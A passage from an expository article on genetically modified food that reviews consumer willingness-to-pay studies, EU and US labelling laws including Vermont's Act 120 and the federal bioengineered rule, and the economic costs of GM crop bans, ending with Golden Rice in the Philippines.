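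Once shoppers in the experiment knew a product was GM, 35 percent would no longer buy it. Another 42 percent would buy it for less, cutting their bids by 26.5 percent on average. The remaining 23 percent bid the same or more. *Consumer Behaviours When Confronted with GMOs in Food* (2005), Ruffieux's summary in Research in Economics and Rural Sociology, compares these figures with the team's opinion surveys, in which 89 percent opposed GM ingredients in their food and 79 percent wanted them banned.

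The refusals were less absolute than the survey answers. Hardly anyone rejected a product with GM traces of up to 0.1 percent, and only a small minority did so at 1 percent, although anyone who thought GM food wrong in any quantity should have refused both. People who had not valued the ordinary version much, and so gave up little by refusing, were also more likely to refuse. The researchers handed out general information about GM crops at the end, but it had no significant effect on the bids.

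Americans demanded a smaller discount for genetically modified food. Huffman and his co-authors recruited 172 adults in Des Moines, Iowa, and St Paul, Minnesota, by dialling random telephone numbers, and paid them $40 each. The invitation mentioned food and household products but not genetic modification, so that people with strong views on it would be no more likely to come. In April 2001 participants bid on vegetable oil, tortilla chips and potatoes, once with a plain label and once with the same label plus a sentence saying the product was made using genetic modification. Before bidding they read statements by biotechnology companies, Greenpeace, an independent panel, or some combination of these.

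Bids for the GM versions were about 14 percent lower on average. But for each food, most people bid the same for both versions, and about 26 percent bid less for all three GM foods. Bids fell as much for oil as for potatoes, although refining removes the added protein from oil. Huffman and colleagues infer from this that people were worried mainly about the environment rather than their health, but participants may not have known what refining does.

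The order of the labels mattered too. People who bid on the GM versions first offered only 4 to 10 percent less for them than for the plain ones, a much smaller discount than the overall average. Those who bid on the plain food first probably noticed the extra sentence more, because it was the only thing that had changed.

Few of the American bidders refused GM food outright. In the group of 88 who saw the GM labels first, more people bid nothing for food with the label than for food without it: 22 versus 12 for chips, 15 versus 7 for potatoes, and 23 versus 19 for oil. This suggests the label put off between 5 and 11 percent of bidders, compared with 35 percent in Grenoble.

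### What the studies say together

*A Meta-Analysis of Genetically Modified Food Valuation Studies* (Lusk, Jamal and colleagues, 2005) pooled 57 estimates, from 25 studies, of how much more people would pay for non-GM food. The simple average was 42 percent, but one French estimate of 784 percent inflated it. Excluding that estimate and giving larger samples more weight lowers the premium to 23 percent, equivalent to a discount of about 19 percent on the GM version.

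Europeans' premiums for non-GM food were about 29 percentage points higher than Americans'. A direct benefit to the eater, such as better nutrition, reduced the premium by 49 points, and in several studies people preferred GM food that offered one. In a mail survey in Mississippi, respondents valued "golden rice", engineered to supply vitamin A, above ordinary rice. More recent work is less encouraging for the industry. Marette, Disdier and Beghin (2020), in *A Comparison of EU and US consumers' willingness to pay*, offered 162 French and 166 American participants hypothetical choices of apples that do not brown when sliced. The Americans valued the improvement only if it came from conventional breeding, and the French did not value it.

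The premium depended heavily on how people were asked. In the pooled analysis, putting real money at stake lowered it by 40 points, which supports the idea that people overstate their objections when the choice is hypothetical. But questioning people face to face raised it by 62 points, perhaps because they wanted to please the researcher. (The article's conclusion reverses this second effect by mistake.) A laboratory auction has both features, so the model predicts a premium about 22 points higher than in a postal survey. Bidding with real money therefore does not reliably produce less opposition than a survey, though the French comparison might suggest it does. The estimates for real money and face-to-face questioning were also among the least certain in the analysis.

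Asking people what they would need to be paid to accept GM food, instead of what they would pay to avoid it, added another 59 points. In a Kansas experiment, researchers gave each of 50 students a bag of GM corn chips, and most would pay nothing to swap it for a non-GM bag. European shoppers in 1996 were closer to the position of people being asked to accept GM food, since they thought of their food as ordinary and felt that somebody had changed it without asking. Studies that make people pay to avoid GM food may therefore understate how much these shoppers resented getting it.

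Dannenberg (2009), *The Dispersion and Development of Consumer Preferences for Genetically Modified Food*, collected 114 estimates from 51 studies and found that a study's method affected its estimate much more than the kind of people in its sample. The median premium for non-GM food was 18 percent, while a few very high estimates pulled the mean up to 45 percent. *Consumers Worried about Genetically Modified Foods despite Mandatory Labeling*, from the German research institute ZEW, reports that German volunteers in a laboratory wanted a price cut of about 50 percent on GM food. Nearly all the studies found that the average person valued GM food less when it brought the eater no benefit, but their estimates of the discount differ too much to be used for setting prices.

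### Why people say one thing and pay another

Economists distinguish stated preference, what people say they would buy, from revealed preference, what they actually buy. In the French research, 92 percent of people said they would rule out GM fries or tomatoes, but 35 percent of bidders refused the GM product they were offered.

Shoppers' survey answers may be sincere even when their bids in an auction don't match them. Noussair told the trade news site Just Food that people answer surveys "in the role of a voter, not in the role of a consumer". A person can want GM crops banned for the sake of wildlife or small farmers and still see no point in paying more for one packet of biscuits, since her purchase alone will not change what farmers plant. If so, the survey is the better guide to how she will vote or which campaign she will support, and the auction is the better guide to what she will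 buy.

Inattention is another explanation, as an experiment by the same French team showed. Huffman and colleagues report that when the GM label was on the back of a chocolate bar, French bidders offered less than 2 percent below the price of an ordinary bar. When the researchers drew attention to the label, the discount rose above 25 percent. Perhaps the bidders hadn't looked at the label because they cared little, or perhaps they cared but assumed that nobody would sell them GM chocolate. A newspaper campaign draws attention to GM ingredients in roughly the same way, so shoppers who bought GM food without objecting might not have done so for long.

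### From the laboratory to the supermarket

Marks, Kalaitzandonakes and Vickner list three main ways to estimate how shoppers might respond to labelled GM food: opinion surveys, auctions, and choice experiments, in which people choose between products that differ in price and other features. A few researchers have also studied purchases in shops.

| Method | What it can show about a shop | What it leaves out |
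|---|---|---|
| Opinion survey | How many people might support a ban or a campaign | Prices, habit and whether anyone reads the label |
| Choice experiment | How people weigh a GM label against price and quality | Usually real money, so people can overstate their objection |
| Auction | What the label costs the seller among people who notice it | Brands, hurry, news coverage and repeat purchases |
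| Purchase records | What people bought with the label on the packet | Whether they noticed it, and products the shop never stocked |

Laboratory auctions can also understate what a person would pay to avoid GM food, because bidders have no good reason to offer more for a bottle of oil than a nearby shop charges.

Real sales support the suspicion that questionnaires are a poor guide to what shoppers buy. In Switzerland, researchers sold bread labelled as made with organic, conventional or GM corn at stalls in five places, and gave buyers a questionnaire asking how they had voted in the 2005 referendum on a five-year GM ban. General political attitudes did not explain what people bought, and offering the GM bread increased total sales.

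The CONSUMERCHOICE researchers compared shoppers' answers with the barcodes of products they had bought in 2006 and 2007. Nearly half of those who had bought a labelled GM product said they had not, and 26 percent of the buyers claimed to be careful never to do so. Only about 6 percent of respondents had bought one, so the project's detailed results do not support the claim in CORDIS's summary that most Europeans bought such products when they had the opportunity. The 6 percent figure also does not show how many people refused GM food, because some had little or no chance to buy it. Researchers found 27 labelled products in Czech shops and 18 in Dutch ones, but only one each in Germany, Poland and Sweden, and none in Greece or Slovenia. Most were cheap soya oil or foods made with it, and households that never buy soya oil may have passed them over for reasons unrelated to GM.

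Most Europeans never faced the choice that both sides in this argument describe. This weakens any claim that consumers rejected GM food in the strict sense. It equally weakens the claim that they would have accepted it, because a cheap bottle of oil on a low shelf, years after the main campaigns, was a weak test. According to CORDIS, retailers' decisions were the main outside limit on what Europeans bought.

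The Grenoble bids suggest why a retailer might have removed GM food even without believing the polls. Noussair and colleagues saw a gain in selling the two kinds separately, but a shop that does so has to pay for separate supplies and shelf space. Suppose it stocks only one biscuit. If it sells a labelled GM biscuit, about a third of the buyers leave and many of the rest want a discount of roughly a quarter. If it sells one guaranteed GM-free, which nobody in Grenoble refused, it keeps them all. Soya is a small part of the cost of making a biscuit, so GM soya could not save the shop nearly enough to make up the difference. The shop would do better without the GM biscuit, even though most of its customers were willing to buy one.

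## Labelling rules and non-GMO certification, 1992 to 2026

The law can require a label on food that contains GM ingredients, or a producer can pay an outside body to certify that its food has none. Europe chose mandatory labels in 1997. American regulators had decided in 1992 that GM food needed no special label, and private certification grew while no label was required. Vermont then passed a labelling law that took effect in 2016. In both places the rules changed companies' recipes more than shoppers' habits.

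### Europe's label and its paper trail

In practice, the EU's first labelling rule and its 1998 extension to soya and maize required a label only if a laboratory could find altered DNA or protein in the food. Refining removes nearly all the DNA and protein, so oil from GM soybeans usually needed no label.

Two European Union laws closed that gap from April 2004: *Regulation (EC) No 1829/2003* (2003) and its companion on record-keeping, *Regulation (EC) No 1830/2003* (2003). They require a label on any food made from a GM crop, even if tests cannot detect the modification. Refined GM soya oil must be labelled, although it cannot be told apart from ordinary soya oil.

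Because a test can't settle whether margarine was made from GM soybeans, the law relies on records. A trader who sells a cargo of GM soybeans must tell the buyer in writing that they are GM. The company that crushes the beans must tell the margarine maker, and every company in the chain must keep records of its suppliers and buyers for five years. An inspector who doubts the label on a tub of margarine can follow the records back to the cargo.

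Companies need no label for traces of GM material of up to 0.9 percent of an ingredient, but only if the traces were accidental or unavoidable, as when ordinary flour picks them up in a ship's hold. A baker who deliberately adds the same amount of GM soya flour has to label the bread. According to *Labelling and traceability*, a guide from the German food-safety authority BVL, a company with accidental traces has to prove it took steps to prevent the mixing. Companies therefore have paperwork to do even when they avoid GM crops.

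The biggest use of GM crops in Europe is animal feed, but meat, milk and eggs from animals that ate GM feed need no label. Since 2008, Germany has let producers mark animal products "Ohne Gentechnik" (without genetic engineering) if they meet conditions on feed. German shoppers who want to know whether animals ate GM feed therefore depend on a voluntary label, as Americans do.

The record-keeping law gives its purpose as letting consumers "exercise their freedom of choice". Yet in several countries shops stocked hardly any labelled products.

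### Why the label left nothing to choose

Retailers' bans had already removed most GM ingredients from food before 2004, but the label gave companies a lasting reason to keep them out. Carter and Schaefer (2018) explain in *Impacts of Mandatory GE Food Labeling* that, under such a law, a food maker can either keep its recipe and print the label or change its ingredients and avoid the label. The better choice depends on how many customers the label would drive away, how much more the non-GM ingredients cost, and what it costs to comply.

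The figures in this example are invented. A European brand sells 50 million packets of biscuits a year and earns 20 cents on each, or €10 million. Its only GM ingredients are soya oil and lecithin, and replacing them would cost €200,000 a year, including tests and paperwork. That equals the earnings on 2 percent of its sales, so the brand should change the recipe if it expects the label to drive away more than 2 percent of its buyers. A manager who had seen the polls would expect that, even if she discounted them heavily.

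An American brand has the same sales and profit, in dollars, but it also uses corn syrup and beet sugar. Making every ingredient non-GM would add 3 cents to the cost of each packet, or $1.5 million a year. The brand should change its recipe only if it expects the label to drive away more than 15 percent of its buyers.

A brand also loses more sales by carrying a GM label when its rivals don't, because wary shoppers can switch. If every biscuit carried the label, no brand would lose much. By 2004 most large European brands had changed their recipes, so any company that went back to GM oil would have been nearly alone in using it. Carter and Schaefer add that a company returning to GM ingredients would save little and would appear to be lowering its quality.

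It is uncertain how much of this was due to the label and how much to the earlier bans. Without the 2004 rules, some European companies might have quietly gone back to GM oil once the campaigns faded, since shoppers could not have told from the packet.

### What Americans could buy instead

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said in 1992 that labels must disclose important differences in the food itself, such as a new allergen or a changed nutrient, and that genetic engineering alone was not such a difference. The FDA still held that position when Vermont's labelling law was about to take effect, according to JD Supra's *Vermont Act 120 and Beyond*.

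Americans who wanted to avoid GM food could buy organic. The agriculture department's first draft of a national organic standard, in 1997, left open whether organic farmers could use GM crops. The public sent in more than 250,000 comments, most of them hostile to the draft, and the final standard of 2000 excluded GM crops. Organic farmers also have to give up most synthetic fertilisers and pesticides, which raises their costs, so shoppers who cared only about genetic engineering were paying for these other restrictions too.

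The Non-GMO Project, a non-profit, began offering a narrower mark in 2010. An outside company checks where each ingredient came from and whether suppliers kept it apart from GM crops, and laboratories test the ingredients most likely to be GM. The limit for GM content in food ingredients is 0.9 percent, as in Europe. Unlike the European label, the standard also covers what farm animals eat.

Brands pay for the review, tests and segregated ingredients that non-GMO certification requires. Even so, more than 60,000 products had earned the mark by 2021, according to *Direct and Indirect Effects of Mandatory GMO Disclosure* (Adalja, Liaukonytė and colleagues, 2021). Sales of products with the mark passed $26 billion in 2019.

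Certified products could still make up a small share of sales in a single category. Adalja and colleagues matched the Non-GMO Project's records to checkout data on breakfast cereal from about 10,000 American grocery stores between 2012 and 2017. Certified cereals made up about 4 percent of the volume sold in seven states where labelling had been disputed and 2 percent elsewhere.

Certified cereals cost about 30 cents an ounce in the seven states, about 20 percent more than the 25 cents for GM cereals from the three biggest makers. *Do Labels Make A Difference* (Pazuniak, 2018), a master's thesis that compared grocery sales in Vermont and Oregon, also found a premium of 5 cents an ounce for non-GMO goods.

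Neither figure measures the price of the mark alone, because many certified cereals, such as those in Kellogg's Kashi brand, also appeal to shoppers as organic or wholegrain. The checkout data leave out manufacturers' costs, so they do not show how much of the premium was profit. But Kellogg's could sell Kashi to people who avoided GM ingredients and its ordinary cereals to everyone else, which few European companies tried to do.

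### The ballots and Vermont's law

In a 2014 poll that Pazuniak cites, 92 percent of Americans said that GM food should carry a label, but voters rejected labelling measures in California in 2012, Washington in 2013, and Oregon and Colorado in 2014. Oregon's failed by 837 votes out of about 1.5 million. Food companies spent heavily against labelling and warned that it would raise prices, so the defeats may be due as much to their campaigns as to polls being a poor guide to how people would vote.

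Legislatures were more willing to require labels. Connecticut and Maine passed labelling laws in 2013, but neither would take effect until enough other states had passed similar laws, which never happened. Vermont's law, Act 120, had no such condition. The state Senate approved it 28 to 2, and the governor signed it in May 2014.

Vermont had tried a similar rule in September 1995, when it began requiring shops to identify milk from cows treated with growth hormone. Shops used small stickers and posted notices, which many shoppers found confusing. A federal appeals court blocked the requirement less than a year later.

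Act 120 required the words "produced with genetic engineering", or a similar phrase, on food with more than 0.9 percent GM ingredients by weight. A company that broke the law faced a fine of $1,000 a day for each product. The National Provisioner, a meat-industry magazine, pointed out that the law exempted most foods containing meat or poultry.

Vermont has only about 620,000 people, but a food maker usually supplies several states from one factory, and a Vermont shop might sell a packet meant for New Hampshire. In early 2016 Campbell Soup broke with the rest of the industry and backed a national labelling law. That March General Mills, Kellogg's, Mars, ConAgra and PepsiCo announced that they would label their products nationwide.

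The law took effect on 1 July 2016. Before the end of the month President Obama signed a federal law that overrode it.

### The sugar market moved first

Food makers could also change their recipes, and the clearest evidence that they did comes from sugar. More than half the sugar produced in the United States comes from sugar beet, almost all of which is GM, and the rest comes from cane, which is not GM. The two sugars are chemically identical, and before 2016 their prices moved together.

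In late 2015 and early 2016, Campbell, ConAgra, General Mills, Hershey and Kellogg's were among the companies that said they would switch from beet sugar to cane sugar. Several gave the Vermont law as their reason. Carter and Schaefer tested for the date when the prices of the two sugars diverged, without choosing it in advance, and found that May or July 2016 was most likely. They then used world sugar prices, which the Vermont law did not affect, to estimate what American sugar would have cost without the law.

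They found that beet sugar sold for about 13 percent less than it otherwise would have, and cane sugar for about 1 percent more. Over the following year, beet processors lost roughly $435 million and cane refiners gained about $40 million. Food makers that kept buying beet sugar paid less for it, so they gained part of what the processors lost.

The cause is not certain, because the United States had restricted sugar imports from Mexico a few months earlier. Adjusting for those restrictions raised the estimated effects to a 16 percent fall for beet and a 13 percent rise for cane. The beet estimate is much firmer than the cane estimate, because it stayed between 10 and 16 percent in every version of the calculation.

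Food makers made these decisions before the law took effect, when they could not yet know how Vermont's shoppers would respond. This was another pre-emptive withdrawal, this time of an ingredient. A label can therefore hurt a GM crop even if no shopper reads it, because food makers may stop using the crop in advance.

### Do labels frighten buyers?

Many scientific bodies opposed mandatory labels, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science in 2012. They feared that people would read the label as a warning about food that was as safe as any other. Economists could look for this effect in real purchases in Vermont.

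Fan, Stevens and Thomas (2022), in *Consumer purchasing response to mandatory genetically engineered labeling*, compared sales of one manufacturer's canned soups in Vermont with sales in Oregon and Washington, where voters had nearly approved labels. In the month Vermont's labelling law was in force, sales of the labelled soups fell by 5.9 percent there relative to the other two states. Sales of products marked non-GMO rose by 2.5 percent and sales of organic products by 1.7 percent. After the federal law ended Vermont's, the non-GMO and organic gains disappeared, and the soups sold 6 percent better than before until the end of 2017.

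The soup maker had put the same label on its cans nationwide months earlier, so shoppers in Oregon could read it too, as *The Food Label Effect*, an article in the University of Wisconsin magazine *Grow*, explains. The 5.9 percent therefore measures what happened when a law and the news about it drew Vermonters' attention to a label already on the cans, not the effect of the label itself. This fits the French chocolate experiment, in which bidders mostly ignored a GM label until the researchers pointed it out.

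Adalja and colleagues found no such drop for cereal. They compared Vermont with a weighted mix of Maine counties whose cereal purchases had followed a similar course before the labelling law. In the six months after July 2016, neither GM nor certified cereals gained or lost a statistically significant share of sales in Vermont. With so few months and only two places to compare, the test could have missed a dip as brief as the one in soup. It also has the same limitation as the soup study, because the cereal labels had gone on nationwide from April. The labels were not easy to notice either, because the companies chose small print and did little to publicise them.

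Adalja and colleagues found that the political fight changed what people bought. After the Vermont House passed the labelling bill in May 2013, the market share of certified cereals rose about 1.6 percentage points more in Vermont than in Maine, which served as the comparison. It also rose more among Vermont households than among households just across the state border in the same television markets.

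The same pattern appeared in other states. Makers introduced 55 new certified cereals between 2013 and 2016, and these sold better in states where more people were searching Google for "GMO". Searches peaked around votes on labelling. The published version of the study, *GMO and non-GMO labeling effects* (2023), attributes 36 percent of the new products' uptake to differences in awareness. This probably overstates the campaigns' effect, because people who already disliked GM food are also more likely to search for it. The Vermont comparison is better evidence because it follows the same places over time.

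Even the largest effect found in an American shop, a 5.9 percent fall that lasted a month, is small compared with the auction results from Grenoble, where a third of bidders refused a GM product outright. One reason is that Americans who wanted to avoid GM food could already buy certified or organic food, so the new label gave them little information. Another is that the three big cereal makers labelled at the same time. Their GM products made up more than 80 percent of the cereal sold, so shoppers who objected to the label had few familiar brands to switch to.

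None of this shows what a label would have done in Britain in 1999, when newspapers were running campaigns against the food.

### Do labels calm them?

The opposite claim is that labels reassure people by giving them control and showing that companies have nothing to hide. The main evidence is Kolodinsky and Lusk's *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food* (2018). They combined telephone surveys in Vermont with online surveys in the rest of the country, using 7,871 responses from three dates before the labels and two after. They reported that labelling reduced opposition to GM food by 19 percent.

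Vermonters rated how strongly they opposed or supported GM ingredients in the food supply, while other Americans rated how worried they were that GM food would harm their health. Both groups used a scale from 1 to 5, with higher numbers meaning more opposition or worry. Because the questions differed, Kolodinsky and Lusk compared the change in Vermont with the change elsewhere, which is reasonable if answers to both questions would respond to events in the same way.

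| Survey | Vermont: average opposition | Rest of the US: average concern |
|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | 3.74 | 3.19 |
| March 2015 | 3.78 | 3.34 |
| March 2016 | 4.01 | 3.16 |
| *Labels required in July 2016* | | |
| November 2016 | 3.47 | 3.36 |
| March 2017 | 3.72 | 3.19 |

Opposition in Vermont fell after the labels appeared, but from an unusual peak four months before the law took effect. By March 2017, opposition in Vermont and concern in the rest of the country were both almost exactly where they had been in March 2014, so a comparison of those two dates alone shows no effect from the labels.

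The 19 percent figure also depends on how the model treats the trend. Averaging the surveys before and after the label gives a relative fall of 0.28 points, or about 7 percent. The 19 percent figure comes from a version that includes a separate trend for Vermont. Opposition there had been rising, so this version projects a continued rise and counts the gap between projected and actual opposition as an effect of the label.

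Opinion may also have softened because the political fight ended. Pazuniak found that support for GM food also rose in Oregon and Colorado after voters rejected labels. If opinion softened where no state law had required a label, the label cannot be the whole reason. Kolodinsky and Lusk write that Vermont had no ballot and so no campaign to sway voters. But the organisers whom Adalja and colleagues interviewed described major local campaigns after the law passed, and the state asked the public for comments while writing the detailed rules.

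Lusk suggested to Purdue University writer Wallheimer that shoppers who saw the label on a brand they trusted might have decided the ingredients were fine. Nobody has tested this explanation. On his blog, Lusk cautioned that the result did not mean people would suddenly support GM food once labels were compulsory.

The surveys are evidence against the fear that labels would worsen opinion of GM food, since opposition was no higher eight months after labelling than before the campaign's peak. This is a weaker claim than the one in the paper's title, but it is consistent with the sales data, where the one measured drop reversed within weeks.

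### The federal disclosure and the 2028 deadline

The 2016 federal law required the agriculture department to write a single national standard, which became compulsory on 1 January 2022. The standard was much less strict with companies than Vermont's law. The label uses the word "bioengineered", which many shoppers do not connect with "GMO". Companies could print the words, a symbol, a code to scan or a number to text. The standard allows accidental GM traces of up to 5 percent of an ingredient, and the law provides no fines for violations.

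The department also decided that food was not bioengineered if tests could not detect altered genetic material in it. This exempted most refined oil, syrup and beet sugar from labelling, and these are the main forms in which Americans eat GM crops. The EU had dropped essentially the same exemption in 2004.

| Scheme | Accidental traces allowed | Oil and sugar too refined to test | Food from animals fed GM crops |
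|---|---|---|---|
| EU law, from 2004 | 0.9% of each ingredient | Label | No label |
| Vermont law, July 2016 | 0.9% of the product's weight | Label | No label |
| US federal rule, from 2022 | 5% of each ingredient | No label, until the court's deadline | No label |
| Non-GMO Project mark, from 2010 | 0.9% in food ingredients | Must come from a non-GM crop | Feed must meet the standard too |

Retailers and campaigners sued in 2020 over the department's rule, which was meant to carry out Congress's order for a uniform disclosure standard. A federal court in California upheld most of the rule in 2022, and both sides appealed. In October 2025 the Ninth Circuit decided for the challengers on the main points in *Natural Grocers v. Rollins*. The court held that failing to detect modified material in a food does not mean the food contains none, according to *Ninth Circuit Reverses Bioengineered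 Food Labeling Exemption for Highly Refined Foods* (2025), on the food-law blog Daily Intake. It also rejected the option to disclose by scanned code or text message alone.

The case then went back to the lower court, which decided the timing on 3 August 2026, according to *Federal Court Sides with the Public's Right to Know* (2026), a press release from the Center for Food Safety, which campaigns for labelling. The exemption for undetectable material and the two electronic options will lapse on 1 January 2028. The government had asked for the electronic options to last until 2029, but the court refused, according to the law firm Wiley's *Court Sets January 1, 2028 Deadline to Address Key USDA Bioengineered Rule* (2026). The department planned to propose a new definition of bioengineered food in the summer of 2026 and new rules on electronic disclosure in the spring of 2027. If it doesn't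 finish in time, companies will have to follow what remains of the old rule.

The trade press expects a large change. The estimate in the title of Inklebarger (2026), *Roughly 80% of US food products will be labeled GMO by 2028*, depends on what the department writes and on how many companies change their recipes first. Jura Liaukonytė, one of the economists behind the cereal study, said in Chicago Booth's *Why the New Federal GMO Food Labels Are Unlikely to Affect Sales* that people who care about GM ingredients have already made their choices. She was talking about the 2022 label, which left out most refined ingredients, but her reasoning also applies to the wider label.

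Beet processors have more reason to worry than cereal makers. Beet sugar was exempt from the 2022 label because its origin can't be detected, but from 2028 that will no longer exempt it. Food makers that switched to cane sugar in 2016 won't need to do anything, while those that still buy beet sugar will have to decide again whether to label it or replace it.

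## What the rejection had cost the technology by 2026

Farmers planted GM crops on a record 216 million hectares in 2025, more than three times the area of 2002 and about a seventh of the world's cropland. The count comes from the research firm AgbioInvestor, as reported in AgriBusiness Global's *AgbioInvestor Updates GM Monitor with 2025 Global GM Crop Data*. ISAAA, a non-profit that promotes the technology, uses a different method and gets slightly higher figures. GM crops spread despite European hostility, but that hostility affected which crops spread and where.

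### Where the crops grow, and where they are missing

The United States grows about 75 million hectares of GM crops and Brazil 70 million. Together with Argentina and Canada, they had 85 percent of the world's GM crop area in 2024, according to Inf'OGM, a French group critical of the technology. American farmers have little room left to expand their use of GM seed. The share of their soybean acres planted with herbicide-tolerant seed rose from 17 percent in 1997 to 68 percent in 2001 and 96 percent in 2025, and GM seed covers more than 90 percent of their corn and upland cotton acres. Growth now comes from other countries. China's GM area rose by 79 percent in 2025 as its farmers took up GM maize and soybeans, and Ghana began growing a GM cowpea.

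The areas in the table come from *世界の遺伝子組換え農作物栽培状況（2025年）*, a chart by Japan's agriculture ministry (MAFF). The numbers of countries come from *The General Equilibrium Effect of Genetically Modified Crops and Trade Policies* (Barbosa, Han and colleagues, 2025), which uses ISAAA's records.

| Crop | GM area in 2025, million hectares | Share of all GM land | Countries that allow farmers to grow it |
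|---|---|---|---|
| Soybeans | 106.2 | 49% | 15 |
| Maize | 74.7 | 35% | 21 |
| Cotton | 22.7 | 10% | 21 |
| Rapeseed | 10.8 | 5% | Not listed |
| Everything else | 1.7 | 1% | Rice 4, potatoes 4, wheat 2 |

The last row includes sugar beet and alfalfa, so GM wheat, rice, fruit and vegetables together cover less than 1 percent of GM land. Americans can buy GM papayas, non-browning apples and pink pineapples, but these are niche products.

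Europe also grows very few GM crops. AgbioInvestor's *Total GM Crop Areas Increased in 2024* (2025) reports that Europe's GM area grew by 37 percent that year, or 179,000 hectares. That implies a total of about 660,000 hectares, or 0.3 percent of the world's GM area. Most of it must lie outside the EU, because Spain and Portugal grow well under 100,000 hectares of GM maize.

### What the bans cost in lost harvests

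The best estimate of what the world gave up is in *National and global impacts of genetically modified crops* (2022), by the Copenhagen economists Hansen and Wingender. They used United Nations data on the yields of 60 field crops in 120 countries from 1986 to 2019. GM versions of only four of those crops were widely on sale, and only some countries let farmers grow them, so the economists could at once compare yields before and after approval, GM crops with other crops, and countries that approved with countries that did not.

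An example with invented numbers shows why they needed all three comparisons. Suppose a country approves GM cotton, and over the next ten years its cotton yields rise by 50 percent while its other crops' yields rise by 20 percent. Cotton has gained 30 percentage points on the other crops. This comparison removes whatever helped all the country's farmers, such as good weather or cheap fertiliser. But ordinary breeding may have improved cotton everywhere. If cotton also gained 5 points on other crops in countries that banned GM cotton, the effect of approval is the remaining 25 points.

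Ten years after the first GM harvest, yields of the approved crops were on average about 40 percent higher than they would otherwise have been. Before approval, yields had followed the same trend as in other countries, which makes it less likely that governments approved GM crops where yields were already rising faster.

Yield gains vary widely around the average. In a warm, poor country like India, GM maize would raise the national maize yield by an estimated 64 percent. In a country with the climate and income of the United States, only cotton yields rose. American farmers could already control weeds and insects with sprays, so GM seed mostly saved them money and work.

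Hansen and Wingender calculate that GM crops added $39 billion to the value of the world's harvests in 2019, and would have added another $69 billion if every country had lifted its bans ten years earlier. By those figures, the world had realised about a third of the potential of the seeds already on sale. It had realised most of GM cotton's potential, because cotton is neither food nor feed and growers can export the fibre freely. Most of GM maize's potential was still unrealised, and without bans the world would have grown 28 percent more maize.

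The largest losses were in sub-Saharan Africa, which grows a lot of maize and cotton and has high losses to pests. Many African governments banned GM crops partly to protect their exports to Europe. European farmers probably lost little in yield, although the study does not count their missed savings on labour and sprays. If European attitudes helped to cause the African bans, much of the harvest lost because of them was outside Europe.

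The $69 billion is a rough estimate. It values the extra crops at existing prices, but 28 percent more maize worldwide would lower the price, so farmers would earn less than the estimate suggests and buyers would gain. It leaves out the higher price of GM seed. It also assumes that farmers in countries with bans would have adopted the seed as quickly as farmers elsewhere did, which is doubtful where seed dealers are few and credit is scarce.

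The estimate also leaves out whatever the world lost when companies shelved GM wheat and GM rice. No GM version of either crop was on sale, so the study used both as comparison crops.

### Can any estimate separate taste from law?

Hansen and Wingender measure what the bans cost, regardless of why countries adopted them, and describe several causes. They think the strength of public opposition when approval first came up largely explains where bans exist today. Procedure also mattered. Bolivia and Colombia allowed safety assessments and field trials to run at the same time and approved GM crops before opposition arrived from Europe. Peru required the assessments and trials to run one after the other, which gave opponents time to organise. Mexico allowed GM soybeans in 2012 but quickly withdrew permission because honey producers feared for their sales to the EU.

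Farm income studies don't separate the causes any better. In *Farm income and production impacts*, Brookes (2022) estimated that GM seed raised farmers' income by a total of $261 billion between 1996 and 2020, about $10 billion a year. His figure includes cost savings, which the Copenhagen study omits, but it covers only farmers who were allowed to plant the seed.

A model by Barbosa and colleagues, at North Dakota State University, comes closest because it treats consumers' taste and governments' bans separately. In the model, people buy GM and non-GM versions of each crop in the ratio

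GM ÷ non-GM = (taste for GM ÷ taste for non-GM) × (price of GM ÷ price of non-GM)^(−σ),

where σ measures how readily people switch when prices change. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that people like GM maize only 0.8 times as much as ordinary maize, that it costs 10 percent less, and that σ is 3. The ratio is then 0.8 × 0.9^(−3), or about 1.1, so the GM kind slightly outsells the other. A moderate dislike can be overcome by a discount. An import ban makes the price infinite in the model, and sales are zero however people feel.

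The taste figures come from the pooled valuation studies by Lusk and colleagues. Barbosa and colleagues' first results show GM crops lowering world soybean prices by 3.6 percent and crop prices overall by 1.3 percent if no country restricts them. They have not yet run the version with today's bans, which would show how much of the loss is due to law. Their model also leaves out animal feed, the main use of GM maize and soybeans. As of December 2025, nobody had published a worldwide estimate that separates the effect of shoppers' dislike from that of government bans.

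### The price of approval

To sell a new trait, a company has to find it, breed it into good varieties and get it approved in every country that will grow or import the crop. A consultancy working for the seed industry's trade body estimated that a trait launched between 2017 and 2022 cost about $115 million and took more than 16 years. Regulation accounted for a little over a third of the cost. The companies supplied the figures and have an interest in lighter rules, so the estimate is probably not too low.

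Costs of this size are hard to recover on small crops. American farmers plant more than 80 million acres of soybeans. If a company charged $10 an acre for a trait, selling it on a fifth of those acres would bring in more than $160 million a year, enough to recover its costs within a year. Farmers plant only about 300,000 acres of lettuce, so even if every lettuce grower bought the trait at that price, the company would need almost 40 years to recover its costs, before interest. Many GM vegetables would therefore still be missing from the market even if consumers had no objection to them.

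The backlash caused some of the regulatory cost. The EU wrote its 2003 rules to end a blockade by member states, and a company that wants to avoid another StarLink must wait for approval in each large importing country before it sells seed to farmers. But regulators would have required some testing anyway, and nobody has measured how much the opposition added.

High approval costs also favour big companies. Since 2017 Dow and DuPont have merged and formed the seed firm Corteva, ChemChina has bought Syngenta, and Bayer has bought Monsanto for about $63 billion. Bayer and Corteva now sell more than 70 percent of the corn seed and about two thirds of the soybean seed that American farmers buy. Campaigners had warned against corporate control of seeds, but they may have contributed to it by making approval more expensive. Patents and the advantage of owning both traits and good varieties probably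 mattered more. Chemical companies were buying seed firms well before the European backlash.

### Golden Rice

Golden Rice was supposed to benefit the people who ate it, which critics said GM crops did not do. Its added genes make the grain produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Many children in poor countries go blind or die from a lack of vitamin A. Scientists announced the first version in 2000, yet by December 2025 no country had it in ordinary commercial production.

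Opposition was only one reason Golden Rice was delayed. The first version contained too little beta-carotene to help much, and a version with far more followed in 2005. Around 2014, trials in the Philippines showed that the line chosen for release yielded less than local varieties, so breeders had to start again with another line. Vandals had torn up one of the Philippine trial fields the year before, but that did not cause the low yields.

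The Philippine government allowed farmers to grow Golden Rice in July 2021. Farmers' and environmental groups led by MASIPAG and Greenpeace went to court the following year, using a legal remedy that protects the constitutional right to a healthy environment. On 17 April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked the permit, along with one for a Bt eggplant. According to Bautista in the *Inquirer*, the court cited the lack of "full scientific certainty" about the crops' effects, a standard no crop could meet if a court applied it strictly.

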